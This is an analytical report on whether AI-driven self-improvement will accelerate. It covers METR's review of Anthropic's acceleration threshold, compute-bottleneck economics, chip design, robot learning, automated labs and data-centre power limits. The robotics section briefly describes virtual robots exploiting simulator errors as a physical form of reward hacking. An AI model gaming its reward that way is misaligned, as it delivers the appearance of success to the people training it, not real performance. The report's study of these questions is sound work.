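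But Tadepalli infers the growth in compute from what a sensible company would do, and Anthropic may not have been able to get chips that quickly or cheaply. If each additional chip costs more than the last, the company would buy fewer, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. Tadepalli estimates that this share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling.

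Growth in experiment compute can explain an acceleration in AI progress only if that growth sped up, since steady growth would also have supported the slower progress of earlier years. Spending figures don't show whether it did. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that total isn't limited to experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies disclose how they allocate compute. Those disclosures could help answer the question if they separated experiments from other uses and went back far enough.

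METR and Tadepalli may also mean different things by AI's share. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then AI caused the whole increase, since without AI it would have had neither the extra ideas nor the extra chips. Tadepalli's split is more useful to a regulator who wants to know what would happen if AI kept improving but experiment compute stopped growing. It implies that limiting this compute would remove a large part of the acceleration. One researcher quoted in METR's assessment said the only remaining bottlenecks were ideas and compute, not code. Speeding up coding further would make little difference to that researcher's work.

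### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches this threshold when it sees, or expects to see, capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to extra compute or other inputs.

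In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that a private version gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2x, though the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

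In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Cotra believes that the observed acceleration was already enough. METR's figure of about 2 doesn't quite establish this, because METR compared recent progress with the average over the previous 19 months, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had a sustained period of faster progress during those months, the acceleration as the policy defines it would be smaller. And if Tadepalli is right that experiment compute explains much of the increase, the observed pace is weaker evidence that AI has doubled the rate of progress.

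## Would limited compute or harder problems stop the acceleration?

If an AI company stopped adding chips, its models could improve only through better software, and each improvement might take more work than the last. Economists have tried to estimate whether this software-only loop would speed up or fade. Most of their central estimates are close to the threshold between the two, and nearly all fall on the fading side once they account for the computing power that experiments need. But these estimates assume a fixed stock of chips, and the leading companies are still adding chips quickly.

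### Why ideas need experiments

To test whether a change to a language model's training helps, researchers have to train one model with it and one without. The comparison is noisy because two runs of the same recipe can give different scores. If scores typically vary by one point between runs, a team needs about 16 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gain. For a half-point gain, it needs about 63. Careful design can reduce the number of runs, but the compute needed to confirm each gain rises steeply as the remaining gains get smaller.

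Some effects also appear only in large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for pretraining by about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier models. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. A laboratory that tested ideas only on small models would have missed most of this progress.

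The same finding suggests that better algorithms could stop helping if training runs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves it at 100. Real algorithms probably aren't limited this sharply, but a self-improvement loop could still produce brilliant algorithms that can't be used until more chips are available.

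Adding AI researchers doesn't by itself overcome limited compute, because they run on chips too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Consider a hypothetical laboratory that uses 20 units of compute to run AI researchers and 80 for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by 46% if experiments kept all 80 units. If the extra researchers take 20 of those units, the gain is only 29%. The best split, 55 units for researchers and 45 for experiments, raises the gain to 35%. Beyond that, adding researchers slows progress.

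### Two answers from the same four companies

How much a shortage of compute would slow progress depends on whether researchers can make up for it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from AI companies' spending. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company buys more of it per researcher, and the size of that response indicates the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one can replace the other. They estimated staff numbers, pay, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving them 27 company-years of data.

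One version of the calculation gave an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, which would make them good substitutes. The other gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

One version counts raw compute as the input, while the other counts near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by the compute in a full training run. Suppose the price of compute falls to a quarter, pay stays the same, and a company starts using 40 times as much research compute per researcher. Measured in raw compute, a fourfold fall in price led to a 40-fold rise in use, so the elasticity is about 2.7. But if training runs have also grown 40-fold, each near-frontier experiment costs ten times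 as much as before. The company still runs the same number per researcher despite the higher price, which implies an elasticity of zero.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Epoch AI later estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which would make the rest nine times as large as those runs. A different ratio wouldn't alter the results if it stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

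The more optimistic estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the level at which compute becomes a hard limit. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, which is true of the other estimate but hard to accept for this one.

### Getting more out of the same chips

An elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on how fast research can go with a fixed amount of compute, however many AI researchers a company has. If labour and compute have equal weight, the ceiling, as a multiple of today's pace, is:

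highest speed = 2^(s ÷ (1 − s))

where s is the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Highest speed with today's compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.67 | 4× |
| 0.71 | 6× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× |
| 1 | No ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI pointed out that the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research is similar, a software-only loop would soon reach its ceiling. Tom Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues that manufacturing has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. An unlimited supply of excellent researchers could test ideas on smaller models, choose and design experiments better, stop failing experiments early and make every piece of code more efficient. He therefore finds a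 ceiling below a tenfold speed-up implausible and puts the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1.

More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Sceptics can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and better algorithms don't provide more of those. But algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though, as Davidson notes, the world could run far fewer such experiments because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips.

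This is a good argument against the idea that the need for near-frontier experiments strictly limits progress. It is weaker evidence of what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year throughout that decade. If many of the best algorithms help only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, some of the decade's progress depended on growth in compute that a software-only loop would not have.

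Davidson expects compute to slow the loop mainly in its late stages, after AI has multiplied research labour about 100,000-fold. Davidson puts the chance that software alone could produce a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year at 10–40%. Effective training compute is the amount of compute that older methods would need to get the same result. Davidson calls these numbers very tentative. They rest largely on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, a condition nobody has been able to test.

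Experiments could replace some of this guesswork. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. They also want to know how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies could afford the largest of these tests. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

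### When each idea is harder to find

Self-improvement could slow even with plenty of compute, because researchers find the easy improvements first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from language models: removing duplicated text from the training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. A laboratory can make each of these gains only once.

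Economists describe this with a simple equation:

growth rate of A = constant × L^a × A^(−b)

A is how much the software achieves with a given amount of compute, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps. If a is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises A's growth rate by 52% rather than 100%, because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by 29% unless labour increases.

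In a software-only loop, doubling software efficiency (A) lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Labour (L) therefore rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate depends on A^(a − b). The loop accelerates if a is greater than b and slows down if a is less than b. Each doubling of A takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before.

The table shows three illustrative cases in which the first doubling takes a year. In the third, ideas get harder to find at the same rate as in the first, but experiments need compute as well as labour. If labour's share in research is 0.55 and compute is fixed, *a* falls from 0.6 to 0.33 and progress slows down instead of accelerating.

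| Case | a | b | Each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder slowly | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| Ideas get harder faster | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.07 | 22 months | 14 years |
| Ideas get harder slowly, compute is fixed | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 35 months | 18 years |

Even the slowest case ends with software about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start, so a loop that fails to accelerate can still change a great deal. The starting speed matters as much as the exponents do. If the first doubling took one month instead of a year, the same slowing loop would finish ten doublings in 18 months.

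The first case, taken literally, leads to infinite progress after about 15 years, because the doubling times shrink towards zero. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) that runaway growth is harder to reach than economic models suggest, because the time per cycle would also have to shrink towards zero. Training a new model takes weeks or months, and a shorter run on the same chips means a smaller model or less data. If each cycle had a minimum length and brought the same percentage gain, progress would be exponential, but its doubling time would stop shrinking.

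Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for acceleration also depends on the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever a exceeds b. At exactly 1, labour's share multiplied by a must exceed b, as in the table. Below 1, compute limits research effort however many AI researchers there are, so growth can keep accelerating only if b is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. They consider a negative b fairly implausible because it would produce an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers.

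### What the published estimates imply

Researchers usually report the ratio of a to b, called the returns to software research. A ratio of 1 means doubling the total research effort doubles the software's efficiency. If the ratio is above 1, a self-improvement loop that needs only labour accelerates.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the case that AI systems able to handle all of AI development might become far more capable on existing hardware. They estimated returns to research effort of between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later got a central estimate of 1.2 from progress in computer vision, while Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho got 0.83 from computer chess. Ho and Whitfill estimated returns for several fields by comparing progress with the number of published papers. They also made an estimate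 from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. In that period its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while language models' training efficiency improved about threefold.

The last two columns below multiply each estimate by labour's share of research, which gives the result for fixed compute and an elasticity of 1. Greenblatt's formula uses a labour share of 0.55. Ho and Whitfill prefer about a third, based on how AI companies divide their spending.

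| Estimate | Returns | Range | With a labour share of 0.55 | With a labour share of one-third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, several fields | None given | 1–4 | 0.55–2.2 | 0.33–1.33 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.04 | 0.63 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
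| Tadepalli, language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's growth | 0.96 | None given | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Most central estimates are above 1 before the adjustment. Only one stays above 1 with a labour share of 0.55, and none do with a share of one-third. The assumption about compute therefore matters more than most of the disagreements about returns. But the ranges are wide enough that acceleration remains possible in several rows.

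The inputs to these estimates are also poor. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as a standard component of today's models first developed for computer vision. Counting only one company's staff and compute leaves out academic research. These omissions could bias the estimates in either direction. The equation comes from studies of whole economies, where inputs and outputs grow by a few per cent a year, and it may not hold when research labour grows a thousandfold.

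Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress that the simple equation combines. Efficiency determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run, and capability determines what share of research tasks they can do. If only efficiency improves, people remain the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks. A self-sustaining loop therefore needs both to improve quickly enough. On Tadepalli's figures, capability easily meets this condition, with returns of 3.45, while efficiency barely meets it, at 1.07. Both met it in 49% of 200,000 simulations, though Tadepalli says this share isn't the probability of an explosion. The share ranged from 0% when efficiency improved slowest to 85% when it improved fastest.

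This model leaves out experiment compute, so 49% is probably too high. The capability figure is also generous, because it measures a task's difficulty only by how long the task takes a person. On that assumption, each time AI becomes able to handle tasks twice as long, it automates about 60% of the remaining human work. A senior researcher may need only an afternoon to choose a research direction, but that could be among the last tasks AI learns to do well.

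The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses the same kind of growth equation in its forecasts. In its newer model, experiment compute is the main constraint once coding is fast, but better research taste can ease that constraint. An AI with better taste learns more from each experiment, so progress could keep accelerating on the same chips if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The group uses AI's progress on other measures to estimate how fast taste will improve. This estimate is one of the least certain parts of the forecast because there is little direct evidence about AI's research judgement.

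### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, he accepted that models had become central to their own development but argued that friction would stop the gains from compounding.

Agents are best at improving a single number, which is one obstacle to acceleration because a leading model has to be good at many things at once. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse at something else. PostTrainBench agents could beat a developer's version on one skill, but they didn't have to preserve the model's other skills.

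Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some researchers can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to hit the same limit because copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, as happened with Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents. When an experiment uses a large share of a company's compute, the company's leaders will still argue over who gets the chips.

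Early gains can look like the start of an explosion when they are only a one-off improvement. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could happen if AI improves only some parts of training. Progress is rapid at first, but the other parts soon limit the total gain, as also happens when only coding gets faster. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

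METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but this doesn't refute the argument, because Lambert had predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step. METR also measured well-specified tasks, where he expected AI to do best. The argument depends on whether new sources of improvement appear as quickly as old ones run out. A series of one-off gains can add up to a long acceleration if each begins before the last has ended, and AI systems that search for such gains may find them sooner than people would. Lambert doubts that AI systems will find the larger ideas that start a new series.

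### Naam's estimate and its critics

The technologist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam argues that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed merely to maintain that pace.

Staff at leading AI companies has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. In the growth equation, with a at 0.6 and b at 0.7, a laboratory would need 2.2 times as many researchers every year just to keep doubling the efficiency of its software annually. No company can hire at that rate for long. AI researchers could make up the shortfall, and do an enormous amount of useful work, without speeding up progress.

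Naam draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research effort at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If AI had no effect on productivity at the start of that period and quadrupled it by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised productivity by about 9%.

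That is more than half the required strength, so Naam's gap of 5 to 10 times needs more pessimistic inputs. With Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift, each point is worth about 6%. Adjusting for labour's 55% share of research effort reduces this to about 3%, a fifth of the required strength. This isn't Naam's own calculation, but it shows that plausible inputs can produce a gap of that size.

The main objection to fitting a curve to past data is that it measures the average strength of a feedback loop that is probably getting stronger. Suppose uplift doubled over the first 12 of those 16 points and doubled again over the last four. It would still have grown by an average of 9% a point, but growth over the last four would have been 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has been increasing and that their result doesn't rule out a self-sustaining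 acceleration soon.

The threshold is also uncertain because it assumes that returns to software research are exactly 1. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported is just enough for the loop to pass. With the chess estimate of 0.83, it rises to about 19%. Naam also compares progress with the *AI 2027* forecast by converting index scores into the length of task that AI can complete. Any such conversion becomes less reliable for models beyond the range where researchers have measured both.

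Naam wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's November assessment weakens the broader claim that progress isn't accelerating, at least for Anthropic. But faster progress isn't necessarily self-sustaining, particularly if much of the speedup came from additional experiment compute. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the conclusion.

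METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't judge how firm that finding is because of Anthropic's redactions. The finding is compatible with most of the sceptics' calculations, which concern what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. Anthropic doesn't expect that to happen soon. In November it disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

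## Can AI speed up chipmaking, laboratory work and other physical processes?

A software-only loop can use only the chips that already exist. AI could ease that limit by helping people design better chips, make more of them and supply the electricity to run them. It already shortens parts of chip design, and it helps robots and laboratories learn more from each trial. It has done much less to shorten the months a chip spends in a factory or the years a new grid connection can take. But those delays vary widely from place to place, so few of them are fixed.

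### Three loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and data. In the chip technology loop, it improves the quality of chips through better designs or manufacturing methods. In the production loop, AI and robots increase the quantity of chips by building and running factories. The production loop also includes power supplies and data centres, because chips can't run without them.

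| Loop | Thinking | Simulation and computing | Waiting and building | Typical cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Propose a change and interpret the results | Run experiments and train the model | Almost none | About three months for a large training run, much less for post-training |
| Chip technology | Design the chip or manufacturing method | Check the design and predict its speed and power use | Make, package, test and install the chips | More than a year after the design is finished |
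| Production | Plan factories, robots and power supplies | Model the site and production line | Obtain materials, build, connect and install equipment | Several years |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the loops in this order. AI companies can record their own software work and train on it, but much knowledge about chips passes from master to apprentice at other companies. Hardware experiments also need physical equipment. Google is a partial exception because it develops both AI models and the chips that run them.

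### What AI has done in chip design

Chip designers first describe what a circuit should do in a language similar to a programming language. Software turns the description into components, and other tools place and connect them. Computers can score a layout by estimating how long and crowded its wires are and whether signals will arrive on time. These estimates provide useful automatic feedback long before anyone makes the chip.

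In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system, later called AlphaChip, that learned to place large blocks such as memory on a chip. It placed one block at a time and learned from a score given to each finished layout. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least comparable to those that took human experts months.

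Other researchers questioned whether AlphaChip was better than existing software. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) found that an older search method and a commercial tool often did better. Google's researchers objected that this test had skipped AlphaChip's training on earlier chips and used much less computing power. Igor Markov, who worked for the design-software company Synopsys, argued in 2024 that the original AlphaChip paper left out information needed to check its claims. *Nature*, which had published that paper, investigated and let it stand, adding a note with more detail on the method.

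Google reported in 2024 that it had used AlphaChip to place 10, 15 and 25 blocks in three successive generations of its AI chips. The wires were 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts. This is good evidence that AlphaChip is useful, but it doesn't show whether AlphaChip beats the best conventional software given the same time and computing power. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Google's chips because the designs are secret. The dispute matters less for self-improvement than it might seem, because both kinds of software can produce a layout far faster than a person.

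AI has also improved individual circuits. Nvidia used reinforcement learning to design adders, the circuits that add numbers. One was 25% smaller than a commercial tool's version at the same speed. The company put nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits in its Hopper chips. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's chips.

Verification, which means checking that a design does what it should, is harder to speed up. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, so simulation can try only a tiny fraction of them. A formal proof can cover them all, provided the specification is right. Missed errors are serious because a chip is harder to patch than a program. In a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects got a working product from their first fabricated version.

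Language models were still weak at hardware design and verification in mid-2025. On an Nvidia benchmark of 783 such problems, the best model solved no more than 34% of the code-writing problems on its first attempt, and tasks involving verification were particularly difficult. Current models probably do much better, given the rapid progress in coding and formal proof since then.

### Following a chip into a data centre

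The timetable below uses illustrative round numbers for an advanced AI chip made in an existing factory.

| Stage | Months | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Design and verify the chip | 24 | Thinking and simulation |
| Make the masks that carry its pattern | 1 | Manufacturing |
| Make the first silicon wafers | 4 | Manufacturing and queueing |
| Package and test the first chips | 3 | Physical tests and diagnosis |
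| Make the first large batch | 4 | Manufacturing and queueing |
| Package the chips and build servers | 2 | Manufacturing |
| Ship, install and test the servers | 2 | Physical work |
| **Total** | **40** | |

If AI reduced design and verification time to zero, 16 months would remain, so the project would be 2.5 times as fast. A fault in the first chips could add eight months for new masks, wafers and another round of tests. Better verification can therefore save factory time as well as design time.

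A company can start designing one chip before it finishes the last, and release a new chip every year even if each takes more than three years to develop. But this overlap doesn't remove the delay in the self-improvement loop, because a model can't benefit from a chip until the chip is running. Suppose better software improves AI by 20% every three months. Over a 16-month wait for a new chip, that compounds to a 2.6-fold gain, which the chip would have to match to contribute as much as software.

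Even after a company installs the first batch of a new chip, its computing power takes time to increase substantially. Davidson and colleagues note that a factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but they estimate that it would take about a year to produce enough to match the existing stock of AI chips. An AI company could benefit sooner by using more of the new chips for its largest training runs.

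### Why robots learn slowly

Jürgen Schmidhuber told Schlak that the true leap will begin when AI can handle the physical world as well as people do. Robots that can operate the machines and tools people use could then build more robots, in what he calls a "civilization of machines".

But robots have to practise, and a physical trial takes time even if the robot decides what to do instantly. Suppose a robot needs two minutes to pack a box and someone needs another minute to empty it. Researchers would need about 900 trials of each robot to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that succeeds 85% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time. Running all 1,800 trials one at a time would take 90 hours. Ten robots working in parallel could finish in nine hours, but differences in their cameras and joint wear would add noise to the results.

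Resetting a trial can be harder than running it, since someone may have to unfold a shirt, clean up spilled coffee or replace a broken part.

Simulators avoid most of this because they can run thousands of virtual robots at once and restart them instantly. Developers vary friction, weight and lighting between trials so that the robot learns to cope with conditions it hasn't met. Training in simulation works well for walking but less well for handling cloth, liquids or tightly fitting parts, because small errors in simulated contact can change the outcome. A virtual robot might also learn to exploit those errors, such as by holding a part at an angle where real friction would let it slip, which is a physical version of reward hacking.

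In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence improved its robot model, π\*0.6, by having it practise real tasks. The model first learned from human demonstrations and then attempted the tasks itself, while people took control remotely to correct some mistakes. A second model learned to estimate how close the robot was to finishing. The company used these estimates to identify which actions had helped, and trained the robot model to favour those actions. On some of the hardest tasks, the robot then completed more than twice as many jobs per hour and failed about half as often. It also ran an espresso machine for 13 hours.

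The robot's improvement still depended on people, who chose the tasks and supplied corrections. Making coffee also allows far more mistakes than making chips. An advanced chip goes through roughly 1,000 manufacturing steps. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time and any failure ruined the chip, only about 37% of chips would survive.

### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, AI chooses experiments and machines carry them out. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported one such project in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). They aimed to make a protein cheaply in a mixture of cell components, without living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, Ginkgo's automated laboratory prepared and measured them, and the results went back to the model for the next round.

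The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of making the protein by 40% compared with the previous best method. It beat that method after three rounds and two months. People helped improve the procedures and handle the ingredients, and the result covered only one protein.

The number of rounds matters as much as the number of experiments. An average round contained about 6,000 mixtures, which machines could prepare in parallel. But the model couldn't use the results of one round to plan the next until the reactions had finished. More machines would allow more mixtures per round but wouldn't speed up the reactions.

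Automated measurements can also be wrong, and a laboratory that trained its next model on the errors would become faster at finding the wrong materials. In 2023, researchers reported that A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that none of them was new. They found the automated analysis of X-ray measurements unreliable, and concluded that many of the supposed discoveries were probably known materials whose atoms were arranged less regularly than A-Lab's predictions assumed.

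### What limits new data centres now?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) published its latest *World Energy Outlook* in November 2026. The IEA expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, twice the current level (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). This projection is based on governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026).

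A few sites could account for much of the growth. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the IEA counted 93 large "AI factories" with a combined projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. Running continuously at full power, they would use nearly 440 terawatt-hours a year, which is most of the projected increase.

*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026), a news report on the IEA's outlook, lists the main constraints as delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Advanced packaging joins processors to stacks of fast memory, so a shortage of either packaging or memory can limit the supply of finished chips even if the factory could make more processors.

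*The IEA Weighs in*, a blog summary of an earlier 2026 IEA report, puts the wait at one to two years for high-end memory, two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expected the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025.

The IEA's satellite tracking showed that the capacity of AI factories more than tripled in 18 months, even with these constraints. But in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) explains that the agency's central forecast stayed close to the previous year's despite the investment boom, because shortages of energy and technology equipment limited how fast data centres could grow.

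The IEA's electricity projections imply slower growth in AI computing power. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year on average. The world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If computing per unit of electricity keeps improving at the rate these figures imply for 2025, the slower growth in electricity use would reduce the stock's growth to about 2.7-fold a year. After five years, the stock would be about 150 times its starting size instead of 390 times. This is a rough comparison of two data sets, but it shows how a power shortage could substantially slow the growth of AI computing without ending it.

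More efficient software could offset some of the shortage. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. However, companies may use the saved energy for more demanding tasks, such as video generation and work by agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text.

### Do physical processes set a fixed speed limit?

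Anthropic acknowledges that chip fabrication, grid expansion or the speed of connections between chips could limit progress more than intelligence does, although it considers a stall unlikely. One argument for a firm speed limit is that thinking faster doesn't make concrete set or a chemical reaction finish any sooner. Some waiting also serves a purpose. To check that a chip will last, for example, engineers commonly run samples at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Testing more samples at once makes the result more reliable but doesn't shorten the test.

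Even this test shows that better methods can shorten a physical process, because its heat reproduces years of wear in weeks. AI might help engineers find measurements that predict failure sooner, though they would have to check those predictions against chips that had actually aged.

Much of the time a chip spends in a factory is also queueing rather than processing. In the simplest model of a queue:

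average time at a machine = processing time ÷ (1 − share of time the machine is busy)

In a basic queueing model, a batch that needs one hour of processing spends an average of ten hours at a machine that is busy 90% of the time, and five hours at one that is busy 80% of the time. A factory can halve the delay by giving up about 11% of its output. Real factories plan their work more carefully than in this model, but they face the same trade-off. They already process urgent batches first, and an AI developer in a hurry could pay for that priority.

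More reliable designs would save more time. In the timetable above, a company that fully trusted its verification could skip the first wafers and their tests and go straight to a large batch, cutting the remaining wait from 16 months to nine. The company would be risking the whole batch, so this makes sense only if verification makes a serious fault very unlikely.

Construction times vary for reasons that have little to do with physics. Exyte, which builds chip factories, has estimated that building one takes about 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. In 2024, xAI set up a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia processors in Memphis in 122 days. It saved time by using an existing factory building, temporary gas turbines and processors that had already been made.

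Delays in connecting to the grid can shrink too. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for connections worldwide, including power plants, storage and data centres. It estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts connect in the near term. AI could help operators predict demand and use existing lines more fully, but regulators would still have to change the rules.

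Some ways of avoiding one delay lead to another. American data-centre developers are planning on-site gas-fired power plants to avoid waiting for the grid. The IEA calculates that these plants would need 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centres use, because demand fluctuates and some generators will be out of service. The plants also have to compete for scarce turbines.

Automated factories could eventually reduce the shortage of labour and equipment, and robots that build robots could make production grow faster and faster. Large increases in production could still take a long time. If the first doubling takes three years and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings would take almost 20 years.

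The case for a fixed limit is therefore weak, but so is the assumption that intelligence alone will remove the delays. Working in parallel helps most when tasks don't depend on one another, as with separate laboratory samples or data centres, and least when each step needs the result of the previous one.

### A speed limit is not a ceiling

A slow loop can still produce large gains. Davidson and colleagues estimate how far each loop could raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) before reaching physical limits. They also estimate the chance that each loop would speed up over time, assuming AI has fully automated the work and people don't obstruct it through regulation or conflict.

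| Loop | Possible gain in effective compute | Chance that this loop alone accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10^13-fold | About 50% |
| Chip technology | A further 10^6-fold | About 65% |
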